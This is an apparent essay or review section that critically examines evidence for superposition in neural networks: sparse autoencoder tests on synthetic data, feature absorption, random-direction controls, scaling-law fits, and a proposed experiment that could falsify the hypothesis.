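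*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another source of apparent polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may seem to represent two concepts when it only tracks the word. The paper points out that earlier work, including Lecomte and colleagues', didn't check whether the inputs that activate a neuron have a word in common. It introduces a measure of this effect for individual neurons, which helps exclude false cases but doesn't show whether a real case comes from a shortage of neurons or an unlucky initialization.

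*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that chance alone doesn't determine which features interfere. The researchers looked for pairs of features that seem unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Interventions based on the interference patterns common to both models also shifted the predictions of larger models in the Llama and Gemma families. If random initial weights alone had determined which features interfere, separately trained models would agree only by coincidence. The result doesn't show what proportion of the interference is systematic, since the researchers selected the patterns that both models had. Nor does it show that a shortage of dimensions is responsible, because similar training text could produce similar patterns.

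Gong and colleagues identified their features with sparse autoencoders, which can themselves mix features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that a learned direction in an autoencoder becomes polysemantic when features are likely to occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Some of the mixing found this way may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the language model.

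## Testing sparse autoencoders on data built from their own assumptions

To measure how much mixing a sparse autoencoder adds, researchers need data with known features, which the toy setup can supply. The experimenter picks a matrix W of feature directions, generates activations h = Wx from sparse feature values x, and checks whether an autoencoder given only h can find the columns of W. This does not require training a small network to store the features first.

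A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer, usually much wider than its input. It computes

z = ReLU(Uh + c)

ĥ = Vz + d

The entries of z are its latents. Each latent has a row of U, which determines when it is active, and a column of V, which is the direction it adds to the output. Training usually minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The second term is an L1 penalty, which favors rebuilding each input from a few latents. Other versions limit the number of active latents directly. When V = W, z = x and d = 0, the second equation becomes the one that generated the data, so the superposition hypothesis is built into the autoencoder's form.

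If the autoencoder finds W, the experiment supports the claim that this method recovers the directions when activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, with statistics like those of the synthetic data. To conclude that an autoencoder trained on a language model has found the model's features, we must also assume that the model's activations have this form and these statistics. The synthetic test can't support that assumption, because the experimenter generated the data to satisfy it.

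Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that sparse autoencoders make it possible to resolve superposition in language models. But interpretable latents only support the premise of superposition if autoencoders give visibly worse results when activations lack the assumed structure, or when something prevents the autoencoders from learning the right directions.

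### Twice as many features as dimensions

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the first such study, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They drew feature directions at random from a sphere, twice as many as there were dimensions, and gave each active feature a uniformly distributed strength. To correlate the features, they sampled from a normal distribution with a random covariance matrix and converted each entry to a percentile, which set the probability that the feature was active. They also made these probabilities decay exponentially from one feature to the next, and rescaled them to fix the average number of active features.

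To measure recovery, they took each true feature's highest cosine similarity to any learned direction and averaged these values. By this measure, the autoencoder recovered the features almost completely over a nearly tenfold range of penalties and with one to eight times as many latents as features. This slightly surprised the authors, who had thought it might find directions that reconstruct the data well but aren't the ones that generated it. That did happen when the penalty was too low, so they warned that a low reconstruction loss doesn't show that the features were recovered.

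They then looked for signs of success that don't require knowing the features: whether some latents never activate, whether the loss stays flat as the penalty rises, and whether dictionaries of different sizes contain similar learned directions. On the synthetic data, these signs pointed to good settings. If the synthetic data resembled real activations, the plots for a small six-layer language model should have looked similar, but they didn't. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. I find this the most informative part of the study because it compared the synthetic data with a real network and could have come out either way. One author later wrote that he strongly suspected undertraining.

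Readers objected that two features per dimension was a very favorable ratio, and asked for assumptions based on the distribution of real activations. An author replied that he hadn't considered how much strong interference matters, that strong interference was clearly the right regime for real networks, and that it probably explained a lot of the mismatch. He also agreed that looking at the real distribution was a good idea. The study had already listed limited superposition as a possible cause of the mismatch, along with background noise and features that lack a single consistent direction.

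How easy such a test is depends on the number of active features as well as the ratio. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so with k features active at strength 1, a linear readout of an inactive feature picks up noise of about √(k/m). Adding more features to the dictionary doesn't change this noise, but it increases the number of inactive features that look active by chance.

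### Absorption without superposition

The method can fail even when features' directions don't overlap. Suppose a general feature has direction a, a specific feature has direction b at right angles to a, and the specific feature is active only when the general one is. The general feature is active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, each with strength 1. An autoencoder can use the true directions, or it can replace b with the combined direction (a + b)/√2. Both options reconstruct every input exactly, but their penalties differ.

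| Input | Probability | L1 penalty with a and b | L1 penalty with a and (a + b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| General feature only | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Both features | 0.05 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The combined direction has the lower loss, but using it requires the general latent to be inactive whenever the specific feature is active. The encoder can do this by computing ReLU(a·h − b·h). The general latent then looks like a detector for the general feature but misses every case that the specific latent covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

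Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, with the frequencies above for the first two. When all four features were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the second feature was active only when the first was, it learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. This result follows from the penalty and the hierarchy, and their paper also includes a proof.

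The perfect recovery of independent features depended on a choice as well, because the autoencoder had exactly as many latents as there were features. With one to spare, a latent for "both active" would lower the penalty in the same way. (If feature strengths vary, there is less to gain, since one direction can't match every combination.)

Absorption in this example also may not be a mistake. The same activations could have come from two mutually exclusive features, one with direction a that is active on 20% of inputs and another with direction a + b that is active on 5%. The data fit this description and the hierarchical one equally well. The absorbing autoencoder is wrong only because the experimenter chose a and b as the features.

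A language model can provide independent evidence. In an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that is active on most words starting with S but inactive on "short". A linear classifier trained on the model's activations recognized the S in "short", and the model could spell the word. A separate latent for "short" had a small component along the classifier's direction, with a cosine of 0.12. Deleting that latent strongly affected the model's answer about the first letter, but no longer did so after the researchers removed this component. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

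*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes training nested dictionaries as a remedy, so that a small set of latents has to reconstruct the input alone before others are added. In its hierarchical toy model, this method recovered the features that a standard autoencoder absorbed.

But a small dictionary creates another problem when features are correlated, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies with four perpendicular features. A general feature is active on a quarter of inputs, and three specific features can be active only when it is, each with probability 0.15. The smallest nested dictionary has a single latent. The best direction for minimizing squared error with that latent alone is the general feature plus about 0.17 of each specific one. The researchers started training from the correct solution so they could observe the loss moving the autoencoder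 away from it.

Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses the word absorption for a different failure, in which specific features such as apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared fruit direction. Suppose k of them are active, each differing from the shared direction by a residual of length α, and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost λk. A single shared latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

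λ > α²k / (k − 1)

Zhang tested the ordering this implies on autoencoders for Pythia-160M, using families of words from the WordNet database. He fixed the statistic on some families, then measured it on others and found partial correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Both fell outside the range from 500 randomized groupings. The formula therefore predicts something about autoencoders trained on real activations, which weren't built from its assumptions. The result doesn't establish whether the language model itself has a separate feature for each fruit.

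### When the data determine the features

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask under what conditions an optimal autoencoder recovers the features. They assume independent features, tied weights, no biases and no L1 penalty. For features stored as antipodal pairs or polygons, they conclude that Wᵀ is an optimal encoder. The latents then equal ReLU(WᵀWx), which is the 2022 readout without its bias.

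When both features of an antipodal pair are active, these latents make the same error as the 2022 network, turning values of 1.0 and 0.8 into 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking and count it as a failure of recovery, although the learned directions are exactly right in this example and no method could restore both values from their difference.

Cui and colleagues prove that the recovered values are also correct in the limit of extreme sparsity, where at most one feature is active at a time. Their theorem requires that no two directions have a positive overlap. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy this, so the guarantee covers at most two features per dimension, a ratio that readers of the 2022 study thought too favorable. In a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer features as sparsity increased. The theorem does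 not cover this test if the network stores more than 40 of the features.

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when there are as many latents as features, but this seems to need a further condition. For example, suppose four features form two antipodal pairs along the axes of a plane. An autoencoder whose four directions are rotated by 45° from the true ones still reconstructs every input perfectly, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t along any axis. An L1 penalty would favor the true directions, since a feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty with them and 1.41 with the rotated ones. This preference for sparse codes identifies the true features here, but it is an assumption about the features that reconstruction alone can't check.

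*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) first examines whether an assumed statistical model determines the features when they outnumber the dimensions. It then proves that its training algorithm can find those features under the same model.

### Harder synthetic data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised the ratio of features to dimensions from 2 to 32, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 features active per input. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was above 0.8.

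When all features were equally frequent, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 99.9%. When the frequencies were very unequal, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

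A large dictionary can reconstruct data well without containing the true features. For a given vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If each further direction accounted for nearly as large a share of what remained, 20 random directions would account for most of the vector. The low recovery rates also give rare features the same weight as common ones. In the unequal setting, the most frequent 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% produce about 99%.

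Korznikov and colleagues call the equal-frequency case the simplest toy setting and argue that realistic data would only be harder. But this case is harder in one respect than the language-model setting they use later, because more inactive features look active. Assuming random directions and equal strengths in both settings, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, about 40 inactive features would have a linear readout above 1, the true strength of an active feature. With 160 active features among 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, only about 5 inactive features would. Still, TopK's success shows that the synthetic data contained enough information to find the directions.

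In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features in superposition. They present it as a lower bound, reasoning that a design that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. Ruling out designs this way is a better use of synthetic data than citing success on it, provided the synthetic task is the easier one. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the benchmark and got the following results for explained variance and average best cosine, the recovery measure from 2022.

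| Design | Variance, 20 active latents | Recovery, 20 active latents | Variance, 100 active latents | Recovery, 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explain almost the same amount of variance, but their recovery scores differ by 0.155. The Matryoshka design, which had solved a small hierarchy, has the lowest recovery on this larger one.

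*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data to test the evaluations instead of the autoencoders. It compares 35 trained autoencoders (five designs at seven sparsity levels) with randomized versions, a version with shuffled decoder directions, and an oracle that returns the exact values of the first 4,096 features. A sound evaluation should rank the oracle highest and the randomized versions lowest. The test needs known features, but it doesn't assume that language models have features of the same kind.

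### Near-random directions in a language model

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a control on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three variants: one with random, fixed decoder directions, one with a random, fixed encoder, and one in which each decoder direction had to keep a set minimum cosine similarity to its random starting point. These are the averages for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

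| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions within cosine 0.8 of the start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions within cosine 0.95 of the start | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Random directions matched to the data's covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

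Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. In a fourth test, a language model described each latent in words and then used the description to predict when the latent would be active. The version within cosine 0.8 scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

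A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen feature perpendicular to that starting point, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically reaches only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction constrained in this way has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, but this doesn't rule out substantial partial alignment. The versions with fixed directions are cleaner controls, and they do clearly worse on explained variance and causal editing. Their encoders can still learn when each latent should be active, though, which is what probing and verbal descriptions test. With a random encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7 on verbal descriptions.

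Across three layers in two language models, the trained autoencoders also scored significantly higher than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Saying that the controls come close would be fairer than the paper's claim that they match the trained autoencoders.

The controls score close to the fully trained autoencoders partly because of how the scores are calculated. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about half the maximum score. In Llama-3-8B, one control collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. On probing, Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept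 by chance.

These results aren't evidence about whether Gemma or Llama uses superposition. A model could store its features exactly as the hypothesis describes while an autoencoder misses them, and near-random directions could score well whether or not the hypothesis is true. The controls do weaken the argument that good scores support the hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of current evaluations rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. But they also infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simplified setup, because its controls also score close to the trained version on Gemma. That doesn't follow, because scores that barely differ between learned and random directions can't show whether TopK found the features.

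*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) randomizes the language model instead of the dictionary and finds broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers. A random transformer has learned no features, although its activations may still reflect the sparse structure of its input text. The geometric measure that Borobia and colleagues used did separate autoencoders for a trained model from those for its random copy, so dictionaries can reflect what a model has learned even when the usual scores don't show it.

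## Designing toy experiments that could fail to show superposition

Since 2022, researchers have changed nearly every part of the original toy model, including its activation function, loss, readout and data. Philosophers of science call this strategy robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins, who made the best-known case for it, proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the problem in different ways. If the models give similar results, the modeler has a "robust theorem" that depends little on the details of any one of them. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen, 2023).

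By this standard, some toy results are much more robust than others. Sparse features share dimensions in networks with ReLU, GeLU or squaring neurons, and even in linear networks with the right loss. Antipodal pairs are less robust, because squaring removes the advantage of negative overlap, and correlated words form clusters and circles rather than pairs.

Philosophers disagree about whether robustness can help to confirm a model's conclusion. Harris lists Weisberg among those who think it can, and Orzack and Sober among those who don't. Bycroft (2010) recounts in *Going Outside the Model* that Orzack and Sober complained that the idea "lacks proper definition". For toy models of superposition, the more pressing problem is that the models share an assumption. Nearly all of these networks receive a list of ready-made features and a reward for preserving them. If networks with different activation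 functions agree, the result probably doesn't depend on a ReLU. But their agreement can't show that language models have such features, because every model in the comparison has them by design.

Philosophers also distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it does happen. A toy model can sometimes explain how something does happen if it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. For example, a model of one planet orbiting the Sun leaves out every other body, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to calculate how much the omissions matter. No comparable theory specifies a language model's features, or how much an error in one of them adds to the loss. Toy models of superposition therefore explain only how a network could store more features than it has dimensions.

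Circularity is a weak objection to the claim that superposition is possible, since anyone trying to show that something is possible may choose favorable conditions. It is a much stronger objection to the claim that language models actually use superposition, because researchers then have to justify the conditions they chose. To support that claim, they need experiments in which the network could plausibly do something other than use superposition.

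### What a better experiment has to change

The 2022 loss compares the output with every feature, so it rewards the network for preserving the features themselves. A fairer test would use a loss that depends on something the network has to compute from the features. Olah and colleagues partly did this in their second toy model, whose target is ReLU(Ax + v). A is a random matrix that combines a few features in each output, and v lowers every output by 0.1 before the ReLU. However, the input still presents each feature separately.

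Keeping the features out of the loss doesn't guarantee that the task is really different. Suppose the target is a weighted sum q·x, with new random weights q for each example, which the network receives only after the bottleneck. If the weights are independent, with average 0 and variance 1, and the network answers q·x′ for some estimate x′, its expected squared error is

E[(q·x − q·x′)²] = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

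A task that tests every feature equally is effectively a copying task, equivalent to the reconstruction loss in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) with equal importances. The result is in doubt only if the network can do well without keeping the features separate.

The statistics of the data need the same care. An experimenter who draws sparse, independent features has already made it easy for them to share dimensions. Using data compiled for another purpose, as Prieto and colleagues did with Wikipedia, removes this choice. But the experimenter has to choose the source, and details such as passage length, before checking whether the features are sparse enough.

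The network must also be able to use a different code, for example by dropping features, merging them, or storing only the answers to the task. A linear encoder rules out many alternatives before training starts, and so does a training rule that keeps every feature's vector long. At least some networks should be wide enough to give every feature its own dimension, so that overlap isn't the only way to keep them all.

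Shi and colleagues define a measure that can count against superposition. It is the lowest error possible with any code without overlap, minus the lowest error possible with the learned code, where both codes have the same width and are read by the same stated class of decoders. The difference is positive only if overlap helps. With a linear decoder and independent features of equal variance, it cannot be positive, however crowded the directions look.

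Tied readouts can distort such comparisons. Shi and colleagues show that if n directions of length 1 form a tight frame in m dimensions, and the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and equal variance, a tied linear readout has n/m times the error of the best linear readout. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is ten times the error. The experimenter should instead state beforehand what kinds of readout are allowed, fit a separate readout after training, and test it on new examples.

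### Untrained networks as controls

If a readout recovers far more features than the layer has dimensions, training may not be the cause. Hänni et al. prove that one ReLU layer with random weights can already make the AND of every pair of input features readable. The inputs are binary, with only a few active at once, and the layer has no biases and draws its weights from a normal distribution centered on zero.

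For each pair of features, the readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights have variance 1 and no other feature is on, the average activations are as follows.

| Features on | Neurons with matching signs | Neurons with opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
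| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. Averages over finitely many neurons are noisy, and other active features add more noise. To keep the error below ε, the layer needs on the order of 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of features affects the required width only through those factors.

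Even if a researcher found every pairwise AND in a trained layer, an untrained layer of the same size might well pass the same test. Newgas's experiment with a frozen random layer is consistent with this, because training the first layer lowered the loss by only a constant factor.

Hänni et al. conclude that a language model may contain many readable features that it never uses. They suggest that this could explain why linear probes have found arbitrary XORs of concepts in language models (the XOR of two concepts is true when exactly one of them is). They also warn that a successful probe may be weak evidence that the model uses the feature, even if the probe's direction explains 80% of the variance.

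Tests of storage need the same control as tests of computation. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that random directions can be enough to recover sparse features, and near-random dictionaries also scored well in several tests of sparse autoencoders. An experimenter should therefore fit the same readout to a trained and an untrained network and report the difference.

A second control would be to freeze a random encoder and train only the layers after it. If this network performs the task as well as a fully trained one, training the encoder did not help. To show that the later layers use a feature, the experimenter has to change it in the hidden vector and see whether the output changes as expected.

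### The prediction that loss falls as 1/m

A test can fail only if researchers state beforehand what would count as failure. Olah and colleagues instead searched for settings that reproduced patterns already seen in a language model. They wanted genuine and interference weights to overlap in size, two training runs to agree only partly, and both properties to last until training converged. A network with 128 features in 16 dimensions met every condition but the last. Because they chose the settings to produce this resemblance, it can't also count as a successful prediction. The same problem arises if researchers choose an embedding width because the network performs well at that width, which is how a second task went unnoticed in the compressed-computation experiment.

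Theory has produced some predictions about real networks. Hänni et al. argue that networks computing with overlapping features need to correct small errors, which would otherwise accumulate from layer to layer. If so, small changes to the activations should barely affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel found such plateaus around the activations of GPT-2 Small. This is weak evidence, as Hänni et al. say, because a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons.

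A more precise prediction concerns the loss of language models, which falls roughly as a power of their size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used overlapping directions to predict how the loss depends on width (the number of dimensions m in the hidden vector) and compared the prediction with existing language models.

Their toy model uses the 2022 equations, but each feature has its own frequency pᵢ, and active features have strengths between 0 and 2. The largest version has 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, with one feature active on average. The argument runs as follows:

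1. Suppose every feature has a direction of length about 1. When features far outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap between two directions is at least about 1/m. Random directions reach this value too.
2. If one feature is active with strength v, the readout of another feature picks up v times their overlap. The square of this error averages about v²/m.
3. A negative bias can remove most of these false outputs, but it has to be a few times larger than a typical overlap, which is about 1/√m. It also weakens the active feature by that amount, which again adds a squared error proportional to 1/m.
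4. With everything else fixed, doubling the width therefore halves the loss.

*Emergent phases of superposition* works out the coefficient for equally frequent features. Let E be the average number of active features and σ² the variance of their strengths. The interference on each output has a variance of E⟨v²⟩/m, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared strength. To keep most inactive outputs at zero, the bias must be about √(2 log(n/E)) standard deviations below zero. Longer weight vectors can make up for this bias at a typical strength, but not at every strength, so part of the error remains. Added up over all features, it is approximately

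2σ²E² log(n/E) / m

This holds only well above a critical width proportional to E log(n/E). With n = 10,000 features and E = 50 active, this expression is about 265. Much narrower networks do better by dropping many of the features, and their loss depends only weakly on width. The calculation treats the stored directions as random, yet it matches the trained networks well. So the 1/m law is an entailed finding, at least approximately, and networks can follow it without learning a special arrangement of directions.

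### Weight decay and feature frequencies

Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay. Strong decay made their networks drop rare features. They also used negative decay, which pulls every feature's vector towards length 1, and set it to −1 in their main experiments on strong superposition. That setting comes close to stipulating that every feature gets a direction, since the network can hardly drop any. *Emergent phases of superposition* partly answers this objection, because there the same model drops features at small widths and represents them all at large ones.

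The control is still useful for comparing the two regimes on the same data. If a network stores only the most frequent features, its loss is ⟨v²⟩ times the total frequency of the features it leaves out. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵅ, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/mᵅ⁻¹, where m is the number of features stored. At α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by only 13%.

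When all features had directions, the exponent depended much less on frequency. In the large toy networks it was 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linearly falling ones. (Two of these fits leave out the two narrowest networks.) For steeper power laws, the exponent was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the 1/m law fails once α exceeds about 1.5. The researchers attribute this to rarer features crowding together, because only about m²/2 directions can all keep their overlaps small. They say they observed the rule but have not derived it.

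### The match with language models

To compare the toy model with language models, Liu and colleagues treated tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads and writes, as the features. Each token's direction is its row in the language model head, the matrix that turns the final hidden vector into a score for every possible next token. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, and for that α the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m.

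Language models use cross-entropy rather than squared error, so the prediction needs another step. Liu and colleagues considered a hidden vector that points exactly along the correct token's row and expanded the cross-entropy for small overlaps. They assumed that the linear term depends on the data and not the width. The squared overlaps are then the main part that depends on width, so this loss also falls as 1/m if the rows' length stays fixed.

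They tested four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four text collections. They fitted the formula

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

with the same C and a throughout, and a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of family and text collection. L₀ covers everything unrelated to model size, including the unpredictability of the text. The fit has 18 parameters and gives a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Using published results for the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

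This is a real success, because nobody tuned the language models to produce it. It also counts against the rival hypothesis that a model stores only its m most frequent tokens. If there were 50,000 tokens with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, that hypothesis would predict an 18% reduction in the width-related loss when going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, while the 1/m law predicts 50%. But hardly anyone expected a 1,000-dimensional language model to ignore 49,000 of its 50,000 tokens, so the prediction was not very risky in that respect.

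The evidence that these models use superposition at all is weaker. Liu and colleagues concluded that they do because there are many more tokens than dimensions and every token's row has a nonzero length. An untrained head would also meet both conditions, and its random rows would have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, roughly what the researchers measured in the trained heads. Choosing tokens as the features therefore settles most of this question before anyone looks at the weights. It also leaves out features such as "this text is in French", which aren't tokens and whose number is unknown. Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support an interpretation of the head, but not that they identify what determines the loss throughout the network.

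Depth also complicates the fit. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the number of parameters grows roughly as depth times the square of width. In the models that Liu and colleagues fitted, size grew roughly as the width to the power of 2.5, so doubling the width went with about 40% more layers, and some of the improvement may come from those layers. The researchers argue that in well-proportioned models the losses from limited width and limited depth should be similar in size, which would keep the exponent near 1. That is plausible, but if so, the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

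*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) separates the effects of width, depth and training time by giving each its own term. Its fits agree well with the Pythia and Chinchilla results, but it fixes the exponents in advance at 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for time. A good fit shows only that these exponents are compatible with the data, and others might fit as well. Training models that differ only in width would be a better test.

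Even a precise exponent of 1 would not show that superposition was the cause, because two other theories mentioned by Liu and colleagues also predict a 1/m loss. In one, that loss comes from averaging over noisy parameters that perform the same task. In the other, it comes from the way a wide model's errors average out when its dataset is fixed. Liu and colleagues think these theories apply mainly when a model has more capacity than its data require, and they believe language models are not in that situation.

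Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. The number of active features would be a natural quantity to vary, but the toy results need reconciling first. Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to this number when it ranged from 1 to about 7.5. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of active features in networks that represent every feature. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two experiments used different frequencies and ranges. But researchers testing language models would have to specify which relation they expect, and would need a way to count active features.

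### An illustrative design

In a hypothetical example of such a test, a library describes its books with 1,000 subject headings, grouped into 100 broader subjects of ten headings each. An average book has ten headings. A real experiment would copy the headings from an existing catalogue, but the arithmetic here assumes they are independent and equally common, so each has a density of 0.01.

The network receives 2,000 numbers per book. Each heading adds its own fixed pattern to these numbers, and the patterns are orthogonal, so the headings don't interfere with one another in the input. Several nonlinear layers compress the input to m hidden numbers, and later layers use these to predict which of 1,000 readers will borrow the book. The loss depends only on these predictions, not on recovering the headings.

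The experiment has two versions, which differ only in the readers' tastes. In the first, each reader likes five headings from five different subjects and borrows any book with at least one of them, so the network has to distinguish individual headings. In the second, each reader likes all ten headings in one subject, so 100 yes-or-no facts about a book are enough.

After training, the experimenter fits a readout (a linear map followed by a ReLU) for each heading and measures its R² on new books. The table gives the average R² that three codes would produce.

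| Width m | Keep m headings, drop the rest | Store the 100 subjects only | Store all headings in superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.97 |

The first column of scores is the fraction of headings kept. For the subject code, a heading has about a 10% chance of being present when its subject is present, so knowing the subject explains about 10% of the heading's variance. The last column assumes evenly spread directions and normally distributed interference, with a variance of 10(n − m)/(m(n − 1)), or 0.04 at a width of 200, and uses the best bias and scale for the readout.

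A random linear encoder would score nearly as well as the last column, because random directions are also spread quite evenly. A score of 0.86 would therefore not show that the network had *learned* superposition. The evidence has to come from comparing the two versions. If training stores the features that a task requires, a network of width 200 should score about 0.86 with the scattered tastes and about 0.10 with the subject tastes. The experimenter should add a little noise to the hidden numbers, since otherwise the network has no reason to discard headings that it doesn't need. (The table ignores this noise.)

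If the score is high in both versions, the headings' directions are probably left over from the random starting weights. To check whether the later layers use them, the experimenter can add one heading's direction to a book's hidden vector. If they do, then with the scattered tastes, the predicted chance of borrowing should rise for the five or so readers who like that heading and hardly change for the others.

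The network could also compute the borrowers first and store those instead of the headings. An average book in the first version has 49 borrowers but only ten headings. By E log(n/E), storing the borrowers would take about three times the width, so narrow networks should be the least likely to do it. The experimenter can test for it with books that have two headings liked by the same reader. If the network stores headings, the hidden vector should be close to the sum of the two headings' separate contributions, whereas a code for borrowers would count the shared reader only once.

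The clearest evidence against superposition would be an average near 0.20 at a width of 200 with the scattered tastes, with about 200 headings recovered almost perfectly and the rest lost. This would be hard to explain away if, in the control with a frozen random encoder, later layers trained on top of that encoder predicted the borrowers better. A superposed code would then have been available and more accurate, and training would still have dropped 800 headings.
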